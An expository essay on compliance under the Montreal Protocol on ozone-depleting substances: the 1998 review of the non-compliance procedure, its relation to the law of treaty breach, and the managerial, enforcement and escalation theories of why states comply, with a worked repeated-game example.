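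The parties had ordered a review in September 1997 and appointed fourteen legal and technical experts to carry it out, with Széll as one of two chairs. They forbade the group to change the indicative list. The table compares the three versions of the procedure.

| | 1990 | 1992 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a case | Another party | Another party, the Secretariat, or the party itself | No change |
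| Time to answer a complaint | "Reasonable opportunity" | Three months, or longer if circumstances require | The same, with a reminder after three months; papers go to the Committee within six |
| Committee | Five parties | Ten parties | Ten parties, each asked to send the same person throughout its term |
| Committee's recommendations | On request | On its own initiative | The same, after identifying facts and possible causes |
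| List of measures | None | Assistance, cautions, suspension | No change |

Many more changes were proposed than the last column shows. In its note, the Secretariat observed that the Committee often worked from data that were 12 to 18 months old, and that it depended on countries to report their own breaches. The Secretariat wrote that "the Parties have accused themselves of failing to comply", and added that effective control was "hardly feasible" using governments' reports alone. It suggested that it should be able to receive information from any source, and pointed out that the European Commission and the committee of a European wildlife treaty already took information from individuals and associations.

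Australia wanted to go further. In its submission, published as UNEP's addendum to *Review of the Non-Compliance Procedure of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), it asked that the Committee act on information from any source and formally determine whether a party was in breach. It argued that non-compliance was a question of fact and only the response was political. It also asked for a majority vote if consensus failed, because a party in breach could otherwise block a decision. Peru wanted the Committee to monitor compliance on its own initiative, and asked whether a party could appeal a decision.

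UNEP's *Report on the Work of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1998) shows how little of this survived. Some experts feared that information from informal sources would contradict the official figures, and that a government would reject any recommendation based on it. One asked who would verify claims from non-governmental sources. The group also declined to let the Committee start cases, saying that experience had revealed no gap. This was weak evidence, because when most reports of breaches come from the governments responsible for them, there is little chance of noticing the breaches that go unreported.

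In response to Australia's request for formal findings, the experts noted that the Committee's report already amounted to a finding in practice. They proposed instead a new function, "to determine the facts and possible causes". One expert objected that only the Meeting of the Parties could determine facts. The group replaced "determine" with "identify", and the version the parties adopted has the Committee identify them "as best it can". The proposal for a majority vote lapsed because the general rules of procedure already dealt with voting.

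Russia asked the group to develop criteria for distinguishing a wilful breach from one that a country could not avoid without outside help. It warned that a "punitive" response would estrange countries from the treaty. Russia was itself in breach at the time, so it had an interest in the distinction, but the problem was real. The group agreed that the Committee needed to look for the causes of a breach, but saw no need for a formal list of criteria because it expected them to emerge from practice.

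The longest argument concerned countries that kept breaking the rules. One proposal would have allowed the Meeting of the Parties to declare such a country "a State not Party to the Protocol", which was close to the American idea of 1987. Its supporters said that the parties could already suspend rights, so the proposal added no new measure. Opponents replied that the procedure was meant to help countries comply, and that a party might remain in breach for several years without wilfully ignoring its obligations. The sponsor then offered a milder text, under which the Committee's recommendations would reflect how seriously the parties viewed disregard for their decisions. One expert still found it unbalanced, since a country might be late only because promised technology had not arrived. The paragraphs of the procedure, as amended in 1998, do not mention persistent breaches.

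### Does the procedure replace the law of treaty breach?

International law had rules about broken treaties long before the ozone procedure. The main ones are in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which is a different agreement from the ozone convention of 1985. Article 60 deals with a "material breach", meaning an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others have three possible responses:

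- All the other parties, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender or altogether.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself, if the breach radically changes everyone's position.

In his 1992 article *Breach of Treaty or Non-Compliance?*, the Finnish international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi asked whether the new procedure displaced these rules and the Protocol's own dispute settlement. If exceeding a limit is a breach of treaty as well as "non-compliance", an aggrieved government could go to arbitration, or stop performing its own obligations, while the Committee was still seeking an amicable solution. If it is only "non-compliance", the government may have given up those remedies in exchange for a place in a political meeting.

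Spain had already raised the issue in 1989, commenting that Article 60 was too general and too old to apply easily to the ozone treaty, though it might serve as a guide. In April 1991 many of the legal experts thought that the non-compliance procedure and Article 11 of the ozone convention could run in parallel, and that parties should be free to use either. One expert wanted Article 11 to take precedence. Another thought nobody should start both at once, and a third proposed that the non-compliance procedure should come first whenever the Meeting of the Parties decided that a matter concerned the application of the Protocol.

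Günther Handl's *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations* (1997) makes the fullest case for the softer procedure. Environmental rules change often and grow more technical, so he expected compliance questions to be frequent and to vary widely in importance. Legal claims against a state are too slow and confrontational for handling such questions, and they suit a state that ignores its duties better than one that lacks the means to fulfil them. They also depend on one state having injured another, whereas a treaty like this one protects something that all countries share. The non-compliance procedure is collective and is meant to bring the country back into compliance.

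Handl objects to suspension because it relies on reciprocity, which environmental treaties lack. If Russia makes too many CFCs and Norway responds by suspending its own limits, the ozone layer could be damaged further. This is a strong argument against a state suspending its own duties, but a weaker one against item C of the indicative list, under which the parties take away the offender's rights, such as the right to trade, and keep their own limits in force. It also does not settle Koskenniemi's question, since a poor remedy can still be available.

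Under the texts, the non-compliance procedure does not replace dispute settlement under Article 11. The 1992 procedure opens by stating that it applies "without prejudice" to that article. The parties had already endorsed this view in decision III/2, calling them "two distinct and separate procedures", as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat records. The 1998 revision did not change this. By April 1998, however, no party had ever used Article 11 for a dispute under either ozone treaty, so in practice the softer non-compliance procedure was the only one in use.

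The procedure is less clear about Article 60. Its opening words do not mention the article, and no paragraph says whether a single party may still invoke it. Doing so under the ozone treaty would be difficult anyway, since few countries could show that another's excess had specially affected them. However, Item C requires any suspension, a severe step, to follow the general international rules on suspending treaties. The experts had this condition in their draft by November 1991.

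The condition also leaves it unclear whether a suspension must be unanimous. Article 60 requires all the other parties to agree to a collective suspension, while the Protocol's rules of procedure allow a majority to decide when consensus fails. Article 60 yields to a treaty's own provisions on breach, so a majority might be enough if the procedure adopted under Article 8 counts as such a provision. The parties did not have to settle this in 2025, because they suspended North Korea's HCFC trade by consensus.

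## The managerial view: most breaches are not deliberate

The managerial approach assumes that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. When one misses a target, the likely cause is an unclear rule or a lack of capacity, and the best response is review, persuasion and help. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out this view in *On Compliance* (1993) and developed it in a book, *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Both were American international lawyers who had served in government, he as legal adviser to the State Department and she as an under secretary of the Air Force, and they took many of their examples from arms control.

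### Why states keep most of their promises

Chayes and Chayes did not claim to have proved that states usually comply. The American lawyer Louis Henkin had written that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all the time, but they knew of no figures to support him. Such figures would be hard to produce. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. Nobody can test the opposite claim either, that states keep a promise only while it serves their interests, because one can always say that a state that kept its promise must have had an interest in doing so.

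They therefore chose the assumption that was more useful for improving compliance. Someone who assumes that states constantly calculate their interests will look for penalties, while someone who assumes that states tend to comply will look at the reports, committees and advisers that bring about most of the improvement in practice.

They thought the assumption was plausible partly because officials have too little time to reconsider every obligation, and so follow the rule unless circumstances change. Once a treaty becomes part of a ministry's routine, an official who wants to break it also has to persuade colleagues who would otherwise keep complying.

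States also help write the treaties that bind them. Before the negotiations on the 1985 ozone convention, the State Department had to clear the American position with the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. Chayes and Chayes argued that if breaches of a treaty are widespread, the negotiators probably struck a bargain that did not reflect the interests of the states living under it.

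Finally, governments feel bound by the law. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system with no treaty against it, the United States would have responded with a military or political move of its own. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries. Governments would also be unlikely to spend years negotiating the wording of treaties if they did not expect it to constrain them.

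The argument from consent fits some parties to the ozone treaty badly. Russia and its neighbours had to meet obligations that the Soviet government had negotiated for a much richer economy. Critics also object that if states sign only what suits them, a high rate of compliance may show only that treaties require little.

### Ambiguity, capacity and time

Chayes and Chayes identified three common sources of breach and compared them to defences in a court case. If the other parties accept a defence, the conduct is not, strictly speaking, a violation.

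The first source is ambiguity. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and they sometimes agree on vague wording because they cannot agree on anything clearer. But a detailed list of prohibitions suggests that anything missing from it is allowed. The postwar trade agreement, for example, prohibited import quotas. When American steel producers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily". The United States had imposed no quota, so whether it had broken the agreement was debatable. The ozone treaty leaves less room for such disputes because its main limits are numbers.

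Limited capacity matters more for the ozone treaty. A government can comply with a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere simply by not testing, but to comply with a limit on CFCs it has to control factories, importers and repair shops, which takes laws, inspectors, customs officers and money. Even rich states struggle to control private companies. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both governments had export controls meant to prevent it.

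Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of the parties had fully reported their CFC consumption as required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. This supports the managerial approach fairly well, because these countries had little reason to hide their consumption. Their first cuts were years away, and until 1999 they only had to stay under the cap of 0.3 kilograms per head.

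The third source is time. Replacing an industry's equipment takes years, so a government making steady progress can appear to be failing when others check it halfway. Treaties often allow for this with transition periods, such as the Protocol's ten-year delay for developing countries. But the parties may tighten the rules before the transition is over. The 1987 text required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption by about the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided that these countries should stop consuming CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A government that had planned in good faith for the original cut would have fallen behind.

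*The New Sovereignty* adds that a state may break a rule because its domestic politics prevent it from acting. This case is harder to classify, because a government whose parliament will not pass the necessary law has not decided to cheat, but foreign money and advice may not help it.

### Why not penalties?

*The New Sovereignty* argues that sanctions are "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted", and unlikely to work. They are expensive for the states that impose them, and they usually need a great power to take the lead, which great powers seldom do. So only some offenders face sanctions, which makes the sanctions look illegitimate.

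In their 1993 article, Chayes and Chayes also questioned how much enforcement a treaty needs. Drivers on American highways commonly go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. Similarly, they argued, a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which the parties decide politically. They thought that others had exaggerated the danger of free riders, states that benefit from an agreement while leaving its burdens to others. A state that gains more from a treaty than it gives up will keep complying even if some parties defect. But if too many parties defect, or an important one does so openly, the treaty may collapse, and the others then have reason to respond more strongly.

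Some of these objections are weaker for the ozone treaty. The parties have the authority to suspend a country's rights, because item C of the indicative list expressly allows it. Suspending trade does not require a great power or an army, since exporting countries only have to refuse licences for one customer and lose little by doing so. The objection that parties rarely use sanctions is stronger, because the first suspension came 33 years after they adopted the list in 1992. But a rarely used penalty may still be effective, since governments may comply to avoid it.

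### The tools and where the ozone treaty has them

Chayes and Chayes matched their remedies to the causes of breach. They proposed better dispute settlement to deal with ambiguity, technical and financial help to deal with limited capacity, and transparency to bring national policies gradually into line with the treaty. UNEP's *Compliance-Related Texts and Decisions of Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of treaty texts, sorts the ozone treaty's rules under similar headings: information on performance, procedures for considering non-compliance, assistance, and dispute settlement.

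Everything else depends on reporting, which works only if governments promise something others can check. Chayes and Chayes showed this with the treaties on oil pollution from ships. From 1954, tankers had to limit the oil they discharged with their ballast water, but nobody could easily measure what they released at sea. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which port authorities could see, and compliance with the new rule came close to 100%. Consumption under the ozone treaty is easier to check than an oil discharge because it can be calculated from factory and customs records, but the Secretariat cannot see it as an inspector sees a tank.

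Review corresponds to the Secretariat's questions about figures that exceed the limits and the Committee's search for "possible causes". That search closely fits the managerial approach, because the right remedy depends on why the country missed its target.

Capacity building corresponds to item A of the indicative list and to the Multilateral Fund. Chayes and Chayes called the Protocol the first treaty whose parties committed to giving developing countries significant financial help with the incremental costs of compliance. Economies in transition outside Article 5 were not entitled to this money.

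Article 11 of the Vienna Convention covers disputes under the ozone treaties. Chayes and Chayes did not expect much from international courts, which generally need the consent of both sides. They put more weight on discussion among the parties and on treaty bodies with the power to interpret the rules. Under the Protocol, the Meeting of the Parties does some of this work, for example by deciding which uses of CFCs count as essential.

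Chayes and Chayes called persuasion "jawboning" and considered it the usual form of international enforcement. A government has to explain itself, and the other parties examine its reasons in public and in private. If it has a good excuse, they can help it or give it more time. If not, its excuses fail one by one until it has to choose between complying and openly breaking the treaty. Chayes and Chayes thought that even a powerful state would find this very uncomfortable.

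Their main example was a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute, and the American government never seriously pursued withdrawal over it. But the Americans had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, so the Soviet Union risked losing that progress as well as the argument.

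The Implementation Committee's exchange with Saint Vincent and the Grenadines followed similar steps and moved the country's target date from about 2035 to 2027. Here too the country faced more than persuasion, because the decision that asked for a new plan also contained a caution.

### Handl's version for environmental treaties

Handl applied much the same reasoning to environmental treaties. He described the non-compliance procedure as forward-looking. It is meant to help the country concerned and protect the treaty from future defectors, more than to declare a country at fault or make it answer for the past.

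He also acknowledged that if the parties adjust their response to each country's circumstances, governments may come to believe that the details of their obligations are negotiable. He accepted some softening of individual rules to keep the treaty as a whole intact, but he wanted flexibility only in the response. He thought that deciding whether a breach had occurred was a nearly judicial task, and that a published list of typical breaches would help keep politics out of it. The legal experts had drafted a list of seven such situations, but the parties failed to agree on it in 1992.

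Handl's account also makes suspension easier to reconcile with the managerial approach. He took the indicative list as a sign that the parties should control penalties together, and that measures by a single state should at least give way to theirs. When the parties decide together, it is harder to accuse great powers of punishing whom they like, although the parties can still treat similar cases differently.

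### Deliberate violators

Chayes and Chayes accepted that some breaches are deliberate. A government may decide to break a treaty, especially if circumstances have changed since it signed. Some governments join human rights treaties to please an audience at home or abroad, with little intention of carrying them out. But Chayes and Chayes thought wilful breaches were infrequent and played down coercion "except in egregious cases", which the process of persuasion was supposed to reveal.

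They said less about what should happen if a government refuses to change after being exposed. Their own examples suggest that threats then matter. The International Whaling Commission had long urged Japan to join a temporary halt to whaling, but Japan agreed only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. In 1989 Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions and other governments indicated that they might not hold their next meeting in Kyoto. American pressure also ended plans for nuclear reprocessing plants in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. These cases fit the book's complaint that enforcement depends on a great power's interest, but they count against its claim that sanctions are likely to fail.

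### What the view predicts

The claim that countries generally tend to comply may be untestable, but the managerial approach does lead to predictions about a single treaty. If it is right, breaches of the ozone treaty should be most common among parties short of money or administrative staff. Rich, stable countries should seldom exceed their limits, and when they do, the reason should usually be an unclear or recently tightened rule. Most parties are developing countries, so the fair comparison is between rates of breach, not numbers of cases.

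If most breaches are not deliberate, governments in breach should also report the excess, explain it and keep sending data, as governments that want to comply would. Israel's emergency order is a partial exception, because the government chose to break the rules but reported the breach and ended it within two years.

The managerial view's most important prediction is that a country will return to compliance once it gets help, such as new equipment for its factories or a customs service that can track imports, without needing a threat. Threats should achieve little if the help does not come. The view would be weakened if a country kept exceeding its limit after receiving the money, or if it complied soon after a warning without any new help.

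These outcomes are hard to tell apart in practice because the parties often offer assistance and issue a caution in the same decision. The most informative cases are those where the assistance and the caution came at different times, or where only one was given.

The official record is also biased towards the managerial view, because governments supply the data and usually the explanation. A country that exceeds its limits for lack of money is therefore more likely to appear in the Committee's reports than one that falsifies its figures.

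## The enforcement view: demanding treaties need penalties

Chayes and Chayes thought that treaties could mostly do without penalties, because governments tend to keep their promises. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was good but argued that most treaties require little more of governments than they would have done anyway. Few members gain much by cheating, so these treaties survive without penalties. Stricter limits on tariffs, weapons or pollution would give governments more to gain by cheating, so a good record under lax limits does not show that they would keep to strict ones.

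### Why a good record may mean little

They illustrated the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done any harm. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and at fifteen in a district that kept its budget. Both sets of orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with little time to rehearse may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't tell from the number of mistakes whether rehearsals matter unless she also considers how difficult the music was.

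Governments also choose what they sign. Negotiators seldom spend years on an agreement that they expect members to break, so if they cannot punish cheating, they will leave out the limits that would tempt members to cheat. Members will then keep the resulting treaties without penalties. A survey of existing treaties will therefore find high compliance and few penalties, whether penalties are useless or essential to the stricter treaties that nobody signed. Social scientists call this a selection problem.

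To get round this problem, a researcher needs to know how difficult each treaty is to keep. Downs and colleagues proposed a measure called depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a pollution treaty, this is the gap between the emissions it allows and the emissions that would have occurred without the treaty. Nobody can observe the second figure, so they suggested estimating it from emissions at the time of signing or by projecting the earlier trend.

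The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured depth. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes when it signs and must get down to 80. Measured against its emissions at signing, the depth is 20 tonnes. Measured against what it would have emitted without the treaty, the depth is 50 tonnes if emissions were on course to reach 130, but only 5 if its industry was already changing its methods and would have got down to 85 anyway. In that last case, we would learn almost nothing from perfect compliance.

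Downs and colleagues found plenty of shallow treaties in arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their land-based missile launchers, but the Americans were building none and the Soviets could finish those under construction. A 1979 treaty reduced launchers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The agreements around the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, since one cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no enforcement provisions. They replied that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what Moscow would have done anyway. That is plausible, but it also lets them discount some of the best evidence against their view.

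### Why a deeper treaty is harder to keep

The argument draws on the theory of repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times. In an example with invented payoffs, two countries decide every year whether to comply with a shallow treaty. If both comply, each gets 3 a year. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 that year, but the other country then stops complying too, and both get 1 in every later year.

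How much the later years matter depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives next year. A government with a δ of 0.9 is patient. One with a δ of 0.3 cares mostly about this year, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election. The two options are worth:

Keeping the treaty: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

Cheating: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

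Keeping the treaty is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives:

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

3 ≥ 5 − 4δ

δ ≥ 1/2

Now take a deeper treaty that is worth 4 a year to each country. Because it requires more, cheating on it also pays more, say 10. Mutual punishment still pays 1. The same steps give:

4 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + δ

4 ≥ 10 − 9δ

δ ≥ 2/3

The deeper treaty is better for both countries, but they need more patience to keep to it. The immediate gain from cheating rises from 2 to 6, while the yearly loss afterwards rises only from 2 to 3.

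If both governments have a δ of 0.6, each gets 7.5 from keeping the shallow treaty and 6.5 from cheating on it, so they keep it. Each would get 10 from keeping the deeper treaty but 11.5 from cheating on it, so they would break it. Sensible negotiators would foresee this and sign the shallow treaty. An observer would then see perfect compliance and no punishment, although both countries would have gained more from the deeper treaty if they could have trusted each other to keep it.

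A stronger penalty changes this. Suppose the other country also cuts off some trade, so that a cheating country ends up with 0 a year instead of 1. Cheating on the deeper treaty is then worth 10, the same as keeping it. A slightly harsher penalty makes keeping the treaty the better choice, and if the penalty works, nobody has to impose it.

A longer penalty has a similar effect. If δ is 0.9 and the countries return to the treaty after the punishment, two years of punishment are enough to protect the shallow treaty, but the deeper one needs three. Downs and colleagues found something similar in a model of two countries that cut their tariffs from 100%, with a δ of 0.95. A 5% cut needed two rounds of punishment, and even the threat of returning to the old tariffs permanently could support a cut of no more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions about what governments gain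 from tariffs.

In these models, the penalty must be at least as large as the cheating country's gain, regardless of the harm to other countries. If a government saves 20 million dollars by exceeding a limit and causes 5 million dollars of damage abroad, making it pay for the damage will not deter it.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, each country immediately sees what the other has done, but under the ozone treaty an excess may take 21 months to appear in the Secretariat's figures. If a country in the example can cheat and get the higher payoff for two years before the other responds, the shallow treaty needs a δ of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the deeper one needs about 0.82 instead of 0.67. Slow reporting therefore weakens penalties, and countries face none for breaches that nobody discovers.

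The opposite error is to punish a country that has done nothing wrong. A rule that ended cooperation at the first sign of excess would have punished Zambia for counting its refrigerants twice, and Zambia might then have retaliated. Downs (1998) thought in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the best response to poor data was to require more evidence before punishing anyone, and to raise the penalty to make up for the cheats who escape. He admitted that this was politically awkward, since leaders who wait for better evidence seem to be ignoring violations.

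The game also assumes that every government can choose to comply. A government that cannot control its importers has no such choice, and a penalty only makes it poorer. Downs accepted that this happens but argued that capacity is partly a choice. Ministers decide how closely to supervise their officials, and they often find the means for closer supervision after a scandal. He also warned that paying countries whenever they miss a target may lead others to conclude that targets are not urgent. His argument applies better to a customs service that a finance ministry has neglected than to a state whose tax revenues have collapsed.

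Finally, the game has two players, whereas the ozone treaty has 198. Members cannot exclude one country from the benefits of a healthy ozone layer, and no single member has much reason to take on the burden of punishing a country that cheats. As Handl objected, responding to excess CFCs with more CFCs would hurt everyone. Downs replied that the punishment need not be of the same kind as the offence. Governments can withhold a loan, stop talks on another subject or restrict trade.

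### Do governments add penalties to deeper treaties?

Downs and his co-workers scored fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed, rating each for depth and strength of enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, a fine or enforcement in domestic courts. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

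This is evidence about what governments believe. Downs acknowledged that they might be wrong to think deep agreements need penalties. He measured depth by how much behaviour had changed since the signing, so a treaty on a subject governments cared about could score highly on both measures even if its penalties did nothing. He also acknowledged that the scale was crude.

The team also compared fourteen of the agreements that began with wide membership and soft obligations to seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement in the smaller, stricter group was 53% deeper on their scale, and membership of the agreements in that group grew by an average of 308%. Seven agreements is a small sample, but the result weakens the objection that penalties permanently deter countries from joining.

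Trade agreements developed similarly. When governments lowered trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also gave the new World Trade Organization (WTO) a stronger procedure for settling disputes. The losing country could veto a ruling under the old system, but a WTO ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

Downs and colleagues also disputed a favourite example of the managerial school, the visible equipment that the 1978 rules required on oil tankers. Port authorities could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about 20,000 dollars a day, far more than the usual fines for discharging oil. The rules made cheating both easier to detect and more expensive, so the case cannot show which change mattered more.

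Fisheries fit the enforcement view better. Rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their catches were often the main violators of weakly enforced fishing agreements. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries ignored the rules.

According to Downs and colleagues, penalties are rare because leaders expect to sometimes want to break a trade rule, when an industry at home demands protection. They therefore agree to penalties that discourage constant cheating but allow an occasional breach. Similar motives may have helped lead the ozone negotiators to reject automatic penalties, though the records of those talks mostly show that they feared driving countries out.

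### Scott Barrett and the cost of staying outside

Scott Barrett, an economist now at Columbia University, has applied the enforcement view to the ozone treaty in the most detail. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a successful treaty must attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. A treaty with strict limits may lose members, and members who fear severe penalties may agree only to weak limits.

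If some countries stopped making CFCs under the ozone treaty, factories elsewhere could make more and sell them abroad, a problem economists call leakage. The treaty's ban on trade with countries that hadn't joined reduced leakage and gave those countries a reason to join. In an earlier article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), Barrett explained that such a ban makes joining worthwhile for a country once enough others have joined.

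As an invented example, suppose the trade affected by the ban is worth 10 a year to a country, and joining costs it 4 a year in phase-out expenses. If half of its trading partners have joined, it keeps trade worth 5 whether it joins or not, so it stays out and saves the 4. If 80% have joined, it gets 2 by staying out and 4 by joining (8 in trade minus 4 in expenses), so it joins. Joining is the better choice once more than 70% of its partners are members. Once everyone is a member, a country that left would save 4 but lose 10.

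A sanction has little effect if nobody expects other governments to carry it out. Barrett thought the ozone treaty's trade ban was credible because members gained by imposing it. They had restricted CFCs at home and did not want foreign factories to undo their cuts. He wrote in 2008 that the parties had never needed to impose the ban because the threat had been enough.

India's experience fits his account, though the threat had partly come true before India joined. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India at first resisted joining and planned to expand its production and use of CFCs. It could not make deals with countries that had signed, so its potential export market was shrinking when it joined in 1992. India had also been promised money for its phase-out, so the case does not show that the trade ban alone would have been enough.

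Barrett contrasted this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Under Kyoto, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. The United States had suggested something similar for the ozone treaty in 1989. This kind of penalty is weak because the offender has to impose it on itself. The offender can demand a generous limit for the next period in return for taking part, or break the new limit as well. Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30% above its Kyoto target, and its government had given up on meeting the target.

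Barrett believes payments cannot replace enforcement. In the 1999 article, he argued that the Multilateral Fund mainly moved the problem, because rich countries now had to be held to paying poor ones as well as to cutting their own emissions. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the Protocol, also identifies the ten-year delay for developing countries as a cause of instability.

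The trade ban is a better explanation of why countries joined than of why they complied, because it targets countries outside the treaty. Barrett pointed out that trade restrictions must also cover members that fail to comply, or a country could join and then ignore its limits. The ozone treaty leaves this to item C of the indicative list, which the parties did not use until 2025. Barrett's stronger claim is therefore about membership, which he thought was the harder problem. States customarily comply with the treaties they have signed, and a government that does not want to comply can stay out, in which case it is not counted in the compliance rate.

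Barrett did not expect the method to work everywhere. For ozone, it helped that depletion harms every country, that the substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and that the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. Broad trade restrictions to protect the climate would be hard to calculate and might start a trade war, so he prefers separate agreements for particular gases or industries. In a January 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate, he and his co-authors still recommended narrow, binding agreements modeled on the ozone treaty.

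### Was the ozone treaty demanding?

Downs and colleagues instead classed the Protocol as shallow, partly because of a 1994 article by Barrett. They also cited the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who had concluded that the treaty wrote down cuts that polluters were already willing to make. Most of the reduction in emissions had come before countries ratified. Downs added in 1998 that the big American producers had developed acceptable substitutes and so had good reason to lobby for the treaty.

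A defender of the managerial approach can reply that the Protocol became demanding and countries still mostly obeyed it. The parties soon replaced the original 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. India had to abandon chemicals it had planned to make more of. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre observed that the treaty had fundamentally changed how some industries did business. To test whether the treaty had only written down what countries would have done anyway, Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions they would expect with and without cooperation. They concluded that the treaty had made a real difference. If so, governments made deep cuts for decades before the parties suspended anyone's rights.

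The enforcement side has two answers. The first is that countries faced the threat of penalties all along. A government that left the treaty would have lost trade, and one that ignored its limits risked a caution, suspension and perhaps the loss of its money from the Fund. Downs counted withholding a promised loan as enforcement, so by his definition financial aid, the managerial school's favourite tool, also carries a penalty whenever it comes with conditions.

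The second answer is that a large cut may not be expensive. If a substitute costs about the same as a CFC, a country can give up every tonne without much temptation to cheat. In the game, the second treaty is harder to keep because a country gains 10 instead of 5 by cheating on it, and the number of tonnes does not matter. This is a good reply, but it does not fit well with Downs and colleagues' definition of depth, which measures how much a treaty changes behaviour and leaves out what the change costs.

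Their argument is also hard to combine with Barrett's. If the Protocol required almost nothing that countries would not have done anyway, it hardly needed a trade ban to make it work. Both arguments can be right only if they apply to different countries. The early cuts were probably easy for the United States, where producers had substitutes ready, and hard for India, which wanted to build up its own industry.

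### What breaches should look like if the view is right

On the enforcement view, compliance would get worse as limits tightened, unless the penalties grew too. Breaches would occur where breaking the rules was profitable, including in countries with competent governments, and not mainly where money and staff were short. A government that broke a rule for profit would also try to hide it, by reporting late, blaming unclear wording or leaving a factory out of its figures.

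On the enforcement view, a country that breaks the rules for gain should return to compliance when it faces a credible threat of losing, for example, its export market or its next grant. Money without conditions should do little, and might prolong the breach if it stops when the country complies. Both views predict that conditional aid will work. If a country complies after donors withhold a payment until it closes a factory, either the money or the threat of losing it could explain why.

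Under the enforcement view, a penalty can also work without ever being used. In December 2003 President Bush lifted American tariffs on imported steel shortly before the European Union was due to impose WTO-approved tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus. Barrett attributes the change to the threat of the European tariffs, which never took effect. Downs concluded that counting punishments cannot settle whether they matter, because punishments are rare both when they are irrelevant and when they deter well.

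That makes the view hard to disprove. The clearest evidence against it would be a party that kept to a strict limit for years even though it had much to gain from exceeding the limit and no reason to fear losing trade or grants. A party that stayed in breach after losing its trade would be weaker evidence, because supporters could always say the penalty was too small.

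## The escalation view: help first, with a penalty behind it

Some scholars see help and penalties as stages of one process, in which the other parties first help a country that breaks the rules and move towards a penalty only if it stays in breach. David Victor, an American political scientist, found early signs of this in the ozone procedure. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) follows the Implementation Committee's work from 1990 to the end of 1995. Most of that work concerned missing data. From 1994, several economies in transition also told the Committee that they had trouble meeting the limits, and in 1995 five of them formally reported that they expected to miss the limits.

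### What discussion achieved

In 1993 the Committee invited nine parties that had persistently failed to report their baseline figures. Six came, and five parties brought the data or sent them shortly before the meeting. A year later it invited seven. Five came, and three of those had just reported. Victor thought the invitations helped by giving officials a deadline.

But reporting was easy, since a government without records could send estimates. Victor concluded that discussion and publicity worked only where a government was responsive and could easily comply. Russia ignored repeated requests even for estimates until the Committee made the data a condition of approving Russia's compliance plan.

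Money had more effect on developing countries. The Multilateral Fund paid for data collection, often by outside consultants, and by 1995 every developing country with a long-running Fund programme had reported its baseline. In 1994 the parties also decided that a country would lose its funding if it had not reported its baseline data within a year of starting a Fund programme.

The Committee used this threat against only one country, Mauritania. After Mauritania repeatedly failed to report its data, the Committee recommended withdrawing the country's Article 5 status, which would have ended its access to both the Fund's money and the later deadlines. Mauritania sent the data within days, while a draft decision was awaiting the Meeting of the Parties.

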